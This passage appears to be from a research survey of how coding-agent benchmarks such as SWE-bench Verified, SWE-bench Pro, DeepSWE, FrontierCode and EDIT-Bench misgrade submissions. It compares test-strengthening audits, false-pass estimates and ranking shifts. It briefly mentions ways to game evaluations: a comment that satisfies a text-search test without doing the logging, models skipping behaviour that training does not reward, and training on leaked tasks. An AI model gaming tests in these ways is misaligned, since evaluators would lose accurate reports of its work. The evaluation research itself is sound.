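One DeepSWE task was to add a new kind of cookie storage to httpx, a Python library for making web requests. The benchmark's tests accepted 42 submissions. In step 1, the agent wrote nine tests, and two of them showed that 11 of these submissions were wrong. Nine of the 11 crashed when a programmer supplied the new storage for a single request, because they handled only storage supplied for a whole session, which is the case covered by the benchmark's tests.

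TestJack then audited three of the other 31 submissions. One, from Claude Opus 4.7, mishandled cookies marked Secure, which a program should send only over an encrypted HTTPS connection. In simplified form:

```python
# Reference edit: copies the Secure mark
store.set(c.name, c.value, c.domain, c.path, secure=c.secure)

# Wrong edit: loses the mark
store.set(c.name, c.value, c.domain, c.path)

# Witness test: only the reference edit passes
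store.update(jar)    # jar holds one Secure cookie
assert cookies_for(store, "http://example.org/") == []
```

The benchmark tests importing with an ordinary cookie, and it tests the Secure mark on cookies that arrive from a website. Each feature works on its own, but importing a cookie marked Secure fails. Someone writing tests without having seen this code would have had little reason to try that combination.

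The three audits produced four witness tests, which refuted 13 of the 31 submissions. One of these tests is debatable. The audited submission, from Claude Opus 4.8, also sends Secure cookies over `wss`, an encrypted connection for live data. This breaks the request's HTTPS-only rule as written, but it doesn't expose the cookies.

Across the three benchmarks, the cheaper version cost $4,037, or 15.4% of the full audit's cost, and caught 72.4% of the submissions that the full audit had refuted. On their own, the tests from step 1 caught 13.4%, and SWE-ABS caught 9.9%. Yao and colleagues conclude that an evaluator has to see the submissions to find most of the mistakes.

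### How far do the two versions agree?

These percentages treat the full audit as the truth. By the same standard, the cheaper version's precision is 49.2%, meaning that the full audit had accepted about half of the submissions it refuted. The published percentages imply these counts:

| | Full audit refutes | Full audit accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper version refutes | 916 | 947 |
| Cheaper version accepts | 349 | 719 |

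The reduced audit refuted 72.4% of the submissions that the full audit refuted, but also 56.8% of those that the full audit accepted. Overall, it refuted 63.6% of submissions. This is only a little better than picking 63.6% of the submissions at random, which would have caught about 63.6% of the full audit's refutations, with a precision of 43.2%.

The comparison with SWE-ABS has the same problem. The cheaper version caught 7.3 times as many of the full audit's refutations as SWE-ABS did, but it also refuted 7.5 times as many submissions, and its precision was no higher. Its higher recall could come entirely from refuting more submissions.

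Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to ambiguous requests. They also note that the full audit runs each new test only on the submission that prompted it, while the cheaper version runs it on all of them. If the shared tests are fair, the 947 extra refutations identify real mistakes that the full audit missed, and about three quarters of the passing submissions are wrong. If many are unfair, the second agent has approved unfair tests, and some of the full audit's refutations would be doubtful too because it relies on the same kind of approval.

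People could settle this by checking a random sample of refutations, as Li and colleagues did for PROBE. The TestJack paper analyses several cases closely but doesn't estimate how often a person would agree with the verdicts.

### Requirements that the request only implies

A request rarely states everything it requires, so TestJack accepts implied requirements as well as stated ones. To judge whether a reader could have worked out an implied requirement, it checks how many models skip it. A model skips a requirement if most of its passing submissions for the task fail the test for that requirement. If more than half of the models skip an implied requirement, TestJack attributes the failures to the request and does not refute any submission for them. Stated requirements count no matter how many models skip them.

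One DeepSWE task adds alerts to a monitoring tool called Updo. After a failure, a service has to pass a set number of checks in a row before the tool reports that it has recovered. With that number set to two, all seven audited submissions reported the recovery correctly and gave the count of successful checks as 2. The reference edit resets the count before reporting it, so it gives 0. The request doesn't specify which count to report, so a test for 0 would be unfair, and the rule excludes it. By this rule, 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks have at least one ambiguous requirement.

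The rule should have kept such tests from counting as refutations. The paper attributes the low precision to ambiguous requests, so the cheaper version's 1,863 refutations apparently include some that the rule would exclude.

Counting models is also a rough guide to what a request means. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that models may recognise a requirement but skip it because training doesn't reward untested behaviour, or may all misread the request in the same way. A mistake that most models make would then be excused as an ambiguity in the request.

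### Comparing scores when the tests change

Under the rule about skipped requirements, the verdict on one system depends on the others. If three of six models skip an implied requirement, their submissions are refuted. If a seventh model is added and skips it too, four of seven have skipped it and none of their submissions are refuted, including the three that were refuted before.

The full audit can also score the same mistake differently in different submissions. If two systems make the same mistake and the agent notices it in only one of them, only that system loses credit. Sharing the witness tests removes this unfairness, but then the result depends on which submissions the program samples. A system that enters later may also face tests that earlier entrants never took.

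Benchmark authors can avoid most of these problems by freezing the enlarged set of tests at intervals, numbering each version and rerunning every stored submission on it. Witness tests suit this well because rerunning them takes little compute. Scores would then be comparable within a version but not between versions. The tests would still target the mistakes of systems already audited, so a new system with unusual mistakes might look better than it is until somebody audits it.

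Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every leaderboard publish an audit trail. It would include the audit's results, any hidden requirements the tests assume, checks for leaked solutions and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. Showing the original and audited scores side by side would let readers see how much of a change in score comes from the tests.

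### Would a maintainer merge it?

A witness test can show only that a program does the wrong thing, while maintainers also judge how the code is written. METR asked four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 changes to their own projects, written by five AI models for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The maintainers were not told who had written each change, and they either accepted it or asked for revisions.

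They also reviewed 47 of the developers' own fixes and accepted only 68%, even though all of them had been part of the projects for years. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below their scores on SWE-bench's tests, compared with 35 points before it.

The adjustment rests on only 47 fixes, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. That would put the adjusted rate in the example between 42% and 62%. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty.

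A more lenient standard gives a similar result. Reviewers also estimated, as a percentage, how close each change was to being acceptable, and they rated about 85% of the developers' fixes at 80% or more. When METR counted every change rated at least 80% as acceptable, the models still scored roughly half as high as they did on the tests. The gap therefore isn't only due to reviewers asking for finishing touches.

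Reviewers gave three main reasons for rejecting changes that had passed the tests: the change didn't properly fix the problem, it broke other code, or the code was poor. If the reviewers were right, changes rejected for either of the first two reasons are false passes, but those rejected only for poor code are not. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, while GPT-5's code quality was considerably worse than that of Anthropic's models.

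Human reviewers can also miss faults outside the changed lines, as in django-11276. METR's reviewers couldn't run the projects' automatic checks, which no longer worked on code that old. They knew that each change had passed the benchmark's tests, which may have made them less suspicious of its behaviour. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the results don't show how maintainers would judge changes written by current models.

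### How FrontierCode turns review into a benchmark

Asking maintainers to read every submission is slow, and somebody has to repeat the work for each new model. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, instead has maintainers write down their standards once for each task. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe the first version, which has 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. Programs and language models then apply the maintainers' criteria to each submission:

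| What the criterion covers | How FrontierCode checks it |
|---|---|
| Correct behaviour | Runs hidden tests. For open-ended tasks, a language model first adapts the tests or the program so that details such as function names match |
| Existing features, build and style | Runs the project's own commands |
| Tests written by the AI system | Runs them on the original code, where they must fail |
| Size of the change | Limits which files and how many lines may change, sometimes with a language model checking where the changes fall |
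| Code quality | A language model compares the change with a written standard |

Some criteria are blocking, meaning that a maintainer would refuse the change over them. The score for a submission is

*score = weighted share of all criteria met, or 0 if any blocking criterion fails.*

A submission that meets every blocking criterion and earns 80% of the total weight scores 0.8, while one that earns 95% but fails a blocking criterion scores 0. A model's average score is therefore lower than the share of its submissions that a maintainer would supposedly merge, unless all of those submissions meet every criterion.

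In one task, a C++ project wants a function called `LOG_WARNING` that prints every warning to the error output, which C++ programs reach through `std::cerr`. For warnings with several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function only for the first:

```cpp
// Accepted
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n"
              << "Second line\n";

// Blocked
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n";
std::cerr << "Second line\n";
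```

Both versions print the same text in the same place, so no test of the output can distinguish them. But if a developer later makes `LOG_WARNING` write to a file, the blocked version will split each warning between two places. A reviewer can object to this future problem, which a test would miss because it can only check what the program does now. Limits on the size of a change similarly catch unrequested rewrites that don't affect the results.

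FrontierCode's criteria are still fixed before anyone submits an edit, so maintainers can fail to foresee a mistake just as test authors can. To reduce the risk, each task's author tries to pass with a wrong solution, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might. The author also writes a correct solution that differs from the reference edit and checks that it passes. Using language models brings other risks. For example, a model allowed to alter the program to fit the tests could accidentally repair the fault that a test was meant to catch.

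Lu and colleagues at Cognition report 81% fewer grading errors than on other benchmarks, but they describe the figure inconsistently. They present it once as a lower rate of false passes than SWE-bench Pro and once as a reduction in both false passes and false failures. They don't report how often the final verdict matches that of a maintainer who reads the same submission, which would be the most direct test of the benchmark's central claim.

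### Incomplete requests in FrontierCode 2.0

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, keeps this method but makes the tasks larger. Its reference edits change 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1, and its tasks have 43% more blocking criteria. Many of these criteria concern thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that a careful programmer could infer from the request and the existing code. For instance, if a request reports a bug in one place and parallel code has the same bug, the submission should fix both.

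TestJack excuses a submission if most models miss an implied requirement. FrontierCode lets a maintainer decide what a programmer should have inferred, even if every model misses it. FrontierCode can therefore measure a weakness that all current models share, but its scores depend on whether the maintainer's expectations are reasonable.

Models' scores are further apart on the new version. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on version 1.1 and 45.5% on version 2.0, while the open model Kimi K3 scored 44.2% and 17.7%. The two versions contain different tasks, so the lower scores don't mean that either model got worse. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page lists the versions as separate benchmarks, probably for this reason.

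Cognition says that its reviews of the tasks often found subtle faults in code that maintainers had already merged, including one security hole, which it reported to the project. In 80% of the tasks, the reference edit differs from the change in the original project, up from 60% in the first version. Some of these edits may differ for other reasons, such as a change to the task itself. Still, if merged code needs this much correction, sympy-23262 is probably not the only SWE-bench task with a faulty reference edit.

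More than 20 developers worked on the benchmark. Each task took over 40 hours, so the 150 tasks in the first version took at least 6,000 hours. Grading another model then takes only computing time. Reviews like METR's need no such preparation, but a maintainer has to spend time on every new submission.

Outsiders can't easily check FrontierCode's verdicts, because Cognition keeps the tasks private to stop models from training on them. Epoch AI takes its scores from Cognition and doesn't rerun the benchmark. Cognition also competes on the benchmark. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised the company's own model with a score of 50.0% on version 1.1, third among the eight models that Cognition later compared on both versions. On version 2.0, SWE-2 scored 23.9% and came sixth, so the new version at least doesn't favour Cognition's model. Kimi K3, which Cognition built SWE-2 from, fell by almost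 the same number of points, which suggests that SWE-2's score dropped because the new tasks are harder and not because the model had been specially prepared for the old ones.

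## When do tests reject correct edits?

Strengthening a test suite usually means adding requirements, and any of them can cause the suite to reject correct edits. For example, a test may require the wording, names or structure of the reference edit even where the request left them open. The stricter suite can then be worse than the weaker one at telling correct edits from wrong ones.

Under the rule proposed in *Relic* (2026), a benchmark may hide its tests but not the requirements they check, so a hidden test can be hard without being unfair. If the request is to read any valid JSON file, a hidden test can use a JSON file nobody has seen before. If the request mentions only JSON and CSV files, the test shouldn't also require YAML.

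### An exact error message

Aggarwal and Hu illustrate the problem with a request that exporting to an unknown format should give a clear error instead of a `KeyError`. The test accepts only one message. In Python, the edits and three possible tests might look like this:

```python
# Reference edit
raise ValueError(f"Unsupported format: '{name}'")

# Another correct edit
raise ValueError(f"Cannot export to '{name}'")

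# Near miss: the error explains nothing
raise ValueError("Error")

# All three tests start like this
with raises(ValueError) as e:
    export(data, "xls")

# Loose test: checks nothing more

# Exact test
assert str(e.value) == "Unsupported format: 'xls'"

# Middle test
assert "xls" in str(e.value)
```

| Version | Loose test | Exact test | Middle test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (`KeyError`) | fail | fail | fail |
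| Reference edit | pass | pass | pass |
| Other correct edit | pass | fail | pass |
| Near miss | pass | fail | fail |

The exact test avoids the loose test's false passes but can reject correct submissions. Which test is more accurate depends on the submissions. If nine give a clear error message worded differently from the one in the exact test, and one gives only "Error", the loose test wrongly passes one submission and the exact test wrongly rejects nine.

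The middle test gives the right result for all four versions, but it isn't perfectly fair either. It would reject the message "This export format is not supported" for not repeating the format's name, although the message is arguably clear.

All three tests meet the fail-before/pass-after requirement.

Aggarwal and Hu found similar requirements in SWE-bench Verified:

| Task | What the request asks for | What the test requires | A reasonable edit that fails |
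|---|---|---|---|
| django-16667 | A date field should not crash on a very large year, month or day | The result is exactly `"0-0-0"` | Returns the submitted values, as the field already does for other invalid dates |
| django-11790 | The username field should state its maximum length in the page's HTML again | The program stores the length as the number 255 | Stores the text `'255'`, which produces the same HTML |
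| django-12308 | A read-only field should display valid JSON, and the request suggests calling `prepare_value` | Data that JSON can't represent appears in Python's format | Calls `prepare_value`, which raises an error on such data |

In the last task, the submission fails because it follows the request's own suggestion.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was supposed to exclude tests like these, since its annotators rated whether valid solutions would fail. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a February 2026 audit that looked for tests the annotators had missed. The audit covered the 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

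| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which enforce details of one implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests, which check functions that the request doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| **Total** | **59.4%** | **82** |

(The percentages are OpenAI's, and the counts follow from them.)

The task pylint-4551 has a narrow test. Pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code, ignored type hints, and the request was to include them. The developers' fix added a helper function, `get_annotation`, and their test file imports it by name, but that name isn't in the request. A submission that draws the right diagram without a function of that name fails with an import error before any test in the file can run.

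The tests in sympy-18199 came from a pull request that fixed three separate issues with one function, `nthroot_mod`. The benchmark's task description covers only one of them, a missing root, but the tests check all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed that issue but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 struggled with, and *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) warns against applying it to the whole benchmark. Unfair tests are one reason a model fails, so choosing tasks by failure makes such tests look more common than they are. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of all 500. That is a minimum, because the audit left out the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently. o3's own edits pass the tests for those tasks, but an equally correct edit with a different design might not.

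OpenAI says in its introduction that the tests for the 82 tasks reject correct submissions, but in its detailed results it refers to faults in the tests, the request or both. Narrow and wide tests alone account for 75 tasks, or 54.3% of those audited.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores because of these faults and because models had been trained on some of the tasks and solutions. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

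### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. An automatic filter used the instructions, the tests and models' attempts to flag 286 tasks as possibly broken. The flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents inspected the repository and ran tests, and a researcher made the final judgement. In the other, five experienced engineers reviewed each task.

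The first review found 200 broken tasks (27.4%) and the second found 249 (34.1%), which OpenAI summarises as about 30%. But "broken" covers four faults that don't all affect scores in the same direction:

- Overly strict tests enforce details that the request doesn't specify.
- Underspecified requests leave out something that the tests require and that a reader couldn't reasonably infer.
- Misleading requests point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.
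- Low-coverage tests check too little, so an incomplete edit can pass.

The first three lead to false rejections and the fourth to false passes. OpenAI gives the share of tasks whose main fault was low coverage, and subtracting it leaves a rough total for the other three:

| | Agents and a researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| All broken tasks | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Mainly weak tests | 4.1% | 9.4% |
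| Mainly unfair tests or requests | about 23% | about 25% |

The number of unfair tasks is nearly the same in the two reviews. Most of the gap between their totals comes from weak tests. This breakdown is approximate because a task can have several faults, and the engineers were more likely than the agents to report more than one.

These figures probably understate how common weak tests are. The filter's evidence included records of failed attempts, which are better at revealing unfair tests than weak ones.

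In the earlier audit, OpenAI called overly strict tests "narrow" and underspecified requests "wide tests". The new name for the second fault places it in the request rather than the test, but either one can be fixed. For sympy-18199, the benchmark's maintainers could remove the tests for the two missing issues or add those issues to the request.

### Searching a whole benchmark for strict tests

Using six engineers per task on every benchmark would be too expensive, so Aggarwal and Hu used two language models to look for tests that are too strict. They gave each model only the request and the tests, and asked it to judge whether every reasonable correct edit would pass if written by competent developers who had seen neither the tests nor the reference edit. Each model scored the task from 1 to 4, and a task counted as too strict if both gave it at least a 3.

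On tasks set aside for checking the method, the models flagged 100 of the 112 whose tests earlier human audits had found too strict. They also flagged 4 of the 94 that annotators had considered fine and that nearly all leading submissions solved. The tests for those four did require one particular choice where the task left a detail open, such as the order of a list, but such a test rejects a correct edit only if the edit makes a different choice, and almost every submission happened to make the required one.

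The models flagged 117 of all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 of all 731 in SWE-bench Pro (35%). The second figure is close to the 34.1% from OpenAI's engineers, but partly by coincidence, because the engineers' total includes weak tests. The models' accuracy is also less certain on SWE-bench Pro, because the 94 tasks known to be fine all came from SWE-bench Verified.

The 30 leading submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. Differences in task difficulty could explain some of that gap, so Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the flagged tests and then regraded edits that had failed. Each loosened test suite still had to fail on the original code, pass on the reference edit and accept the submissions that had passed before. Of the 2,186 regraded edits, 1,331 (61%) passed.

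Some of those edits are probably wrong, because loosening any test lets more edits through. To measure this effect, Aggarwal and Hu made the model loosen tests for 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged. Of the 417 edits that had failed the original tests, 120 (29%) passed the loosened ones, 96 of them in five tasks. In four of those five, the edits that the researchers inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one, so the original tests had correctly rejected them.

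If all 1,331 edits were correct, the median submission would gain 45 tasks, or 9 percentage points. Aggarwal and Hu treat this gain as an upper limit. The model that loosened the tests had also been one of the two judges, so its edits to the tests aren't an independent check on the flags.

The task pylint-4661 shows how loosening a test can make it accept too much. The request was to stop storing data in a folder called `.pylint.d` and use the standard location, `~/.local/share/`. The developers' test requires the cache folder instead, and none of the 30 leading submissions passed it. All 30 pass the loosened test, but it accepts almost any full path that mentions pylint, including `/tmp/pylint`, which the request gives no reason to use.

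### The EDIT-Bench problems that no model solved

All 40 models that EDIT-Bench's creators tested failed the same 15 of its 108 core problems. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur examined 12 leading models' answers to these 15 problems and concluded that the benchmark was at fault in 11 and the models in the other four. In one of those four, the request was to make a program asynchronous, so that it can do other work while it waits for a download. Ten of the 12 models added the right keywords but kept a download function that makes the program wait.

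Several of the 11 faulty problems have tests that reject correct code. In Problem 30, a test expects the program to accept that

*5 = 1² + 1² + 1² + 2²,*

although the right-hand side is 7. Seven models wrote code that correctly returns `False`, and all seven failed.

Problem 53 asks for error logging, and its test searches the source code for the text `traceback.format_exc()`. One model wrote this instead:

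```python
logger.error("Error during run: %s", e, exc_info=True)
```

Setting `exc_info=True` also records the full details of the error, and Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur describe it as Python's recommended practice. The test searches for specific text, so it rejects an edit that uses this setting instead. A comment containing the expected text would satisfy the search without logging anything.

Other problems have more ordinary faults. The test environment for Problem 83 never copies a file that the program needs. In Problem 39, the tests create stand-ins for missing packages only after the program has crashed for lack of them. The request in Problem 32, written in Chinese, is ambiguous because the word 功能 can mean either a function in the code or a feature of the program. All 12 models added the feature to an existing loop, while the tests required a separate function.

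A submission must pass every test, so one impossible test makes a problem unsolvable. If all 11 faulty problems are unsolvable, a perfect model would score at most 97 out of 108, or about 90%. But a lucky guess could solve some of them, such as Problem 32. The classification also rests on one researcher's reading, and the paper's appendix explains only 12 of the 15 problems, eight with benchmark faults and four with model errors.

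### Names that the request doesn't give

An unstated name like `get_annotation` is a bigger problem than an unstated value, because it can keep the whole test file from loading. In compiled languages, one missing name can stop the tests from building.

*ALIAS* (2026) found the same weakness in graders for TLA+, a language for describing how a system should behave. In one task, five AI-written descriptions failed a grader that looked for names the task hadn't given, but all five passed a grader that checked behaviour. *ALIAS* recommends stating every name that the grading depends on, or separately reporting results for tasks with hidden names.

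A missing name can also be the agent's mistake. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents build software features in stages, and 1,304 stages failed the hidden tests for new behaviour. In 236 of these (18.1%), the tests didn't compile, nearly always because of something the agent had done. Most of those errors were mismatches such as missing names or wrong parameter types. About three quarters of the missing names appeared in the specification for the current stage or an earlier one, but the agents hadn't used them.

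Whether a name is fair to require also depends on where else a programmer could find it. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) rates each detail by how easy it is to recover without the reference edit:

- 0 if the request states it
- 1 if it is in the repository
- 2 if a convention narrows the choice
- 3 if the author of the reference edit chose it freely

On this scale, `get_annotation` would probably score 3. A benchmark can give the AI system such names as hints, but each one reveals part of the reference edit's design. In the experiments, giving more names sometimes helped but didn't consistently raise the share of tasks solved.

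### Comparing the safeguards

Researchers who generate new tests have tried several ways to keep them fair, which differ mainly in the standard they use for a correct edit.

SWE-ABS uses a language model to loosen tests that depend on the reference edit, then confirms that the reference edit still passes. This check doesn't show whether other correct edits would pass. Yu and colleagues still had to repair the tests for 53 of the 500 tasks by hand, so the automatic loosening had left unfair tests in at least one task in ten.

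PROBE discards any new test that fails on a behaviour-preserving rewrite of the reference edit. Such a failure is firmer evidence than a model's opinion, because the test has rejected working code. This check is part of a filter that also includes a review by a language model. The filter removed 302 of 1,316 candidate tests (23%), but that total doesn't show how many failed on a rewrite.

The third approach is to judge each test against the request, without using the reference edit. The reviewing agent in TestJack does this, as do Aggarwal and Hu's two judges. This approach can catch a strict test even if nobody has written the correct edit that the test would reject. Judging every task in both benchmarks, along with the extra tasks used for checking, cost only $94. Showing the judges the reference edit made little difference. It changed 5 of 138 verdicts, while rerunning the same prompt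 changed 6.

Requirements can come from the existing code as well as the request. The code may already establish what an error should look like or where a function belongs. *FeatureArc* examined the first unmet requirement in each of 60 failed stages. The specifications stated or implied it in 46 stages, and it followed from the starting code in the other 14. A judge that saw only the specifications might have called those 14 requirements unfair.

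A judge can also guess wrongly about what the code contains. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* searched repositories for 31 names. The judging model correctly identified whether a name was new or already there in all 31 cases when it had the search results, but in only 18 without them. Aggarwal and Hu acknowledge that their judges, which can't see the repository, may make mistakes in both directions. OpenAI gave the agents in its second audit access to the repository for this reason.

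*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) checks the requests instead of loosening the tests. Three models from different companies are given the original code and the hidden tests, but not the reference edit, and assess whether each request specifies all the public behaviour that a competent engineer would need to pass the tests. The benchmark keeps a request only if all three models approve it, and 4,404 requests passed. Of these, 575 described tasks that no system had solved without seeing the tests, so the models didn't reject requests just because the tasks were difficult.

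This method leaves the tests as strict as they were, which avoids the risk of letting wrong edits through. But the people who wrote the requests had seen the tests, so they could have copied a mistake from a test into the request. The two would then match, but both would be wrong.

### Why rewriting the reference edit isn't enough

A rewrite that preserves behaviour changes nothing that a user of the program can observe. In the export example, every rewrite would still produce the message "Unsupported format: 'xls'", so the test for that exact message would pass on all of them.

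Rewriting the reference edit can catch tests that depend on how the code is written. In Problem 53, for example, replacing `traceback.format_exc()` with an equivalent call would make the test fail. Rewriting can't catch tests that depend on visible choices the request left open, such as where to store data, which new functions to offer and what to do with invalid input, because the rewritten edit makes the same choices as the original.

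Aggarwal and Hu's scale gives a rough idea of how much this leaves out. A score of 3 means that the tests accept only one of several visible choices, and a score of 4 means that they depend on details such as private functions, internal values or arbitrary return values. Of the 117 flagged tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 78 scored 3. Rewriting couldn't have exposed the fault in those tasks, or in some that scored 4, such as one whose test requires `"0-0-0"`. The projects' developers wrote these tests, so the proportions may differ for model-generated tests.

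Edits written independently by different people or AI systems are a better source of alternative designs. FrontierCode tries its tests on one alternative solution per task. Leaderboard submissions are more varied, but someone has to decide which of the failing ones are correct without relying on the tests being checked. Even a large collection can miss a reasonable design because models often make the same choice, as all 12 did in Problem 32.

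## Why do estimates of false passes differ, and do they change the rankings?

Estimates of how many passing submissions to SWE-bench Verified are wrong run from 1% to 20%. The papers also use two different units. Some report the points by which a system's resolve rate falls, and others the share of its passing submissions that fail new tests. To convert one into the other:

*share of passing submissions rejected = points lost ÷ original resolve rate*

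Li and colleagues regraded ten systems on 500 tasks each with PROBE, which writes tests to catch planted wrong edits. PROBE rejected 8.5% of the 3,851 submissions that had passed, lowering the mean resolve rate by 6.58 points from 77.02%. Yu and colleagues regraded 30 systems with SWE-ABS, which rejected 19.8% of passing submissions and lowered the mean by 14.56 points from 73.61%.

| Method | Judged wrong | Passing submissions | Share | Systems |
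|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTBoost, as run in the SWE-ABS study | 105 | 11,041 | 1.0% | Top 30 at the end of 2025 |
| UTBoost, as run in the PROBE study | 129 | 3,851 | 3.3% | Ten leaders in January 2026 |
| TestJack | 61 | 805 | 7.6% | GPT-5.6-sol, two attempts per task |
| PROBE | 329 | 3,851 | 8.5% | Ten leaders in January 2026 |
| PatchDiff, extrapolated | about 97 | 877 | 11.0% | Three older systems |
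| SWE-ABS | 2,184 | 11,041 | 19.8% | Top 30 at the end of 2025 |

### Why the estimates differ

UTBoost, which asks a language model for extra tests, gave very different results in two studies. Across the five systems with published UTBoost results in both, its tests rejected 20 submissions in the SWE-ABS study and 68 in the PROBE study. Li and colleagues had generated new tests with GPT-5-mini, while the original UTBoost used the older GPT-4o. The number of rejections can therefore depend heavily on which model writes the tests, even when the method stays the same.

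The systems matter too. PatchDiff, which looks for differences in behaviour from the reference edit, examined systems that solved 58.5% of the tasks on average. Weaker systems submit more wrong edits, so with the same tests, more of their passing submissions will tend to be wrong. That could explain why PatchDiff's figure is higher than PROBE's. It can't explain the gap between PROBE and SWE-ABS, because eight systems appear in both studies:

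| System | Original score | With PROBE's tests | With SWE-ABS's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 72.4% | 62.2% |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 71.4% | 65.4% |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 68.8% | 61.2% |
| EPAM with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 69.4% | 63.8% |
| ACoder | 76.4% | 69.0% | 61.8% |
| Warp | 75.6% or 75.8% | 69.4% | 62.4% |
| TRAE (June 2025) | 75.2% | 66.2% | 58.0% |
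| Harness AI | 74.8% | 67.8% | 60.4% |

Of roughly 3,060 passing submissions from these systems, PROBE rejected 287 (9.4%) and SWE-ABS rejected 584 (19.1%). Warp's original score differs slightly between the two studies.

Some of that gap arises because SWE-ABS searches more widely than PROBE. PROBE had new tests for only 211 tasks, while SWE-ABS rejected submissions on 251. Unfair tests probably account for some of the rest. But even without the 53 tasks whose new tests needed manual repair, SWE-ABS's overall share is 15.2%, still well above PROBE's.

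The estimates also define a wrong edit differently. PROBE and SWE-ABS judge edits by the reference edit, while TestJack judges them by the request. Wang and colleagues, who built PatchDiff, counted only clear mistakes and treated every undecided case as correct, which lowered their estimate.

On other benchmarks, judging by the request appears to be the stricter method. Yao and colleagues ran SWE-ABS and TestJack on the same 2,931 passing submissions to DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon. SWE-ABS rejected 8.5% of them, and TestJack's full audit rejected 43.2%. DeepSWE's long requests give an auditor plenty to check, while a SWE-bench issue often describes only one symptom.

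TestJack's rule about implied requirements that most models skip may also lower its figure for SWE-bench Verified. The sample has only one model, so that model's failure to meet a requirement could be enough to excuse the failure. Yao and colleagues describe applying the rule to the cheaper version of the audit, which they did not run on this benchmark, so the size of any effect is unknown.

PROBE and UTBoost rejected only 14 of the same submissions. If each had picked its rejections at random, they would have shared about 11:

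*329 × 129 ÷ 3,851 ≈ 11*

So a rejection by one method barely helps predict whether the other will reject the same submission. Each probably misses many wrong edits, partly because the two methods have tests for different tasks. Together they rejected 444 submissions, or 11.5%. If all those rejections were correct, PROBE's 8.5% would be too low. But Li and colleagues report a manual check only for PROBE's rejections, so some of UTBoost's could be mistakes.

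For the leading systems of 2025, a false-pass share of around 10% seems easier to defend than either 1% or 20%. This figure is a judgement rather than a measurement, because nobody has settled the ambiguous cases.

### How far do the rankings move?

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Without ties, the formula is

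*ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ [n(n² − 1)],*

where *n* is the number of systems and *d* is the difference between a system's old and new rank. The squaring means that one move of ten places counts as much as a hundred moves of one place.

For the 30 systems in the SWE-ABS study, the squared differences in rank add up to 752, which gives a rank correlation of 0.83. Letting tied systems share a rank gives 0.82, the figure in the paper's main results, though its appendix reports 0.79. TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code fell from first to fifth, and live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro rose from second to first. Some systems that started lower in the ranking moved more. Sonar's agent rose from eighth to second, and TRAE's June entry dropped from seventh to eighteenth.

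PROBE's tests changed the ranking of the ten leading systems less. The correlation calculated from the published scores is 0.91, and the top four systems kept their places. Atlassian Rovo Dev fell from joint fifth to eighth, and Warp rose from eighth to joint fifth.

Papers sometimes count how many systems changed rank, which can make a small change in the ranking look large. In the SWE-ABS study, UTBoost's tests changed the ranks of 24 of the 30 systems, yet the new ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with the old one. The systems' scores are so close that losing one or two tasks is enough to change a system's rank. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, reports that about 25% to 41% of rankings on SWE-bench Lite and Verified changed in UTBoost's original study. That figure also doesn't show how far the systems moved.

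Rankings hardly change when the systems' scores are far apart. Yu and colleagues also regraded 29 models that used the same simple agent program and had original scores from 8.0% to 74.4%. The models lost between 2.4 and 19.0 points, but their published ranks before and after regrading have a correlation of 0.99. The top 30 systems, by contrast, were all within 8.4 points of each other.

### Even and uneven inflation

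If a system's resolve rate is *r* and a share *f* of its passing submissions is wrong, its corrected score is *r(1 − f)*. When *f* is the same for every system, the order stays the same and the gaps shrink. With *f* at 20%, scores of 78% and 76% become 62.4% and 60.8%. But if *f* is 20% for the first system and 15% for the second, the corrected scores are 62.4% and 64.6%, which puts the second system ahead.

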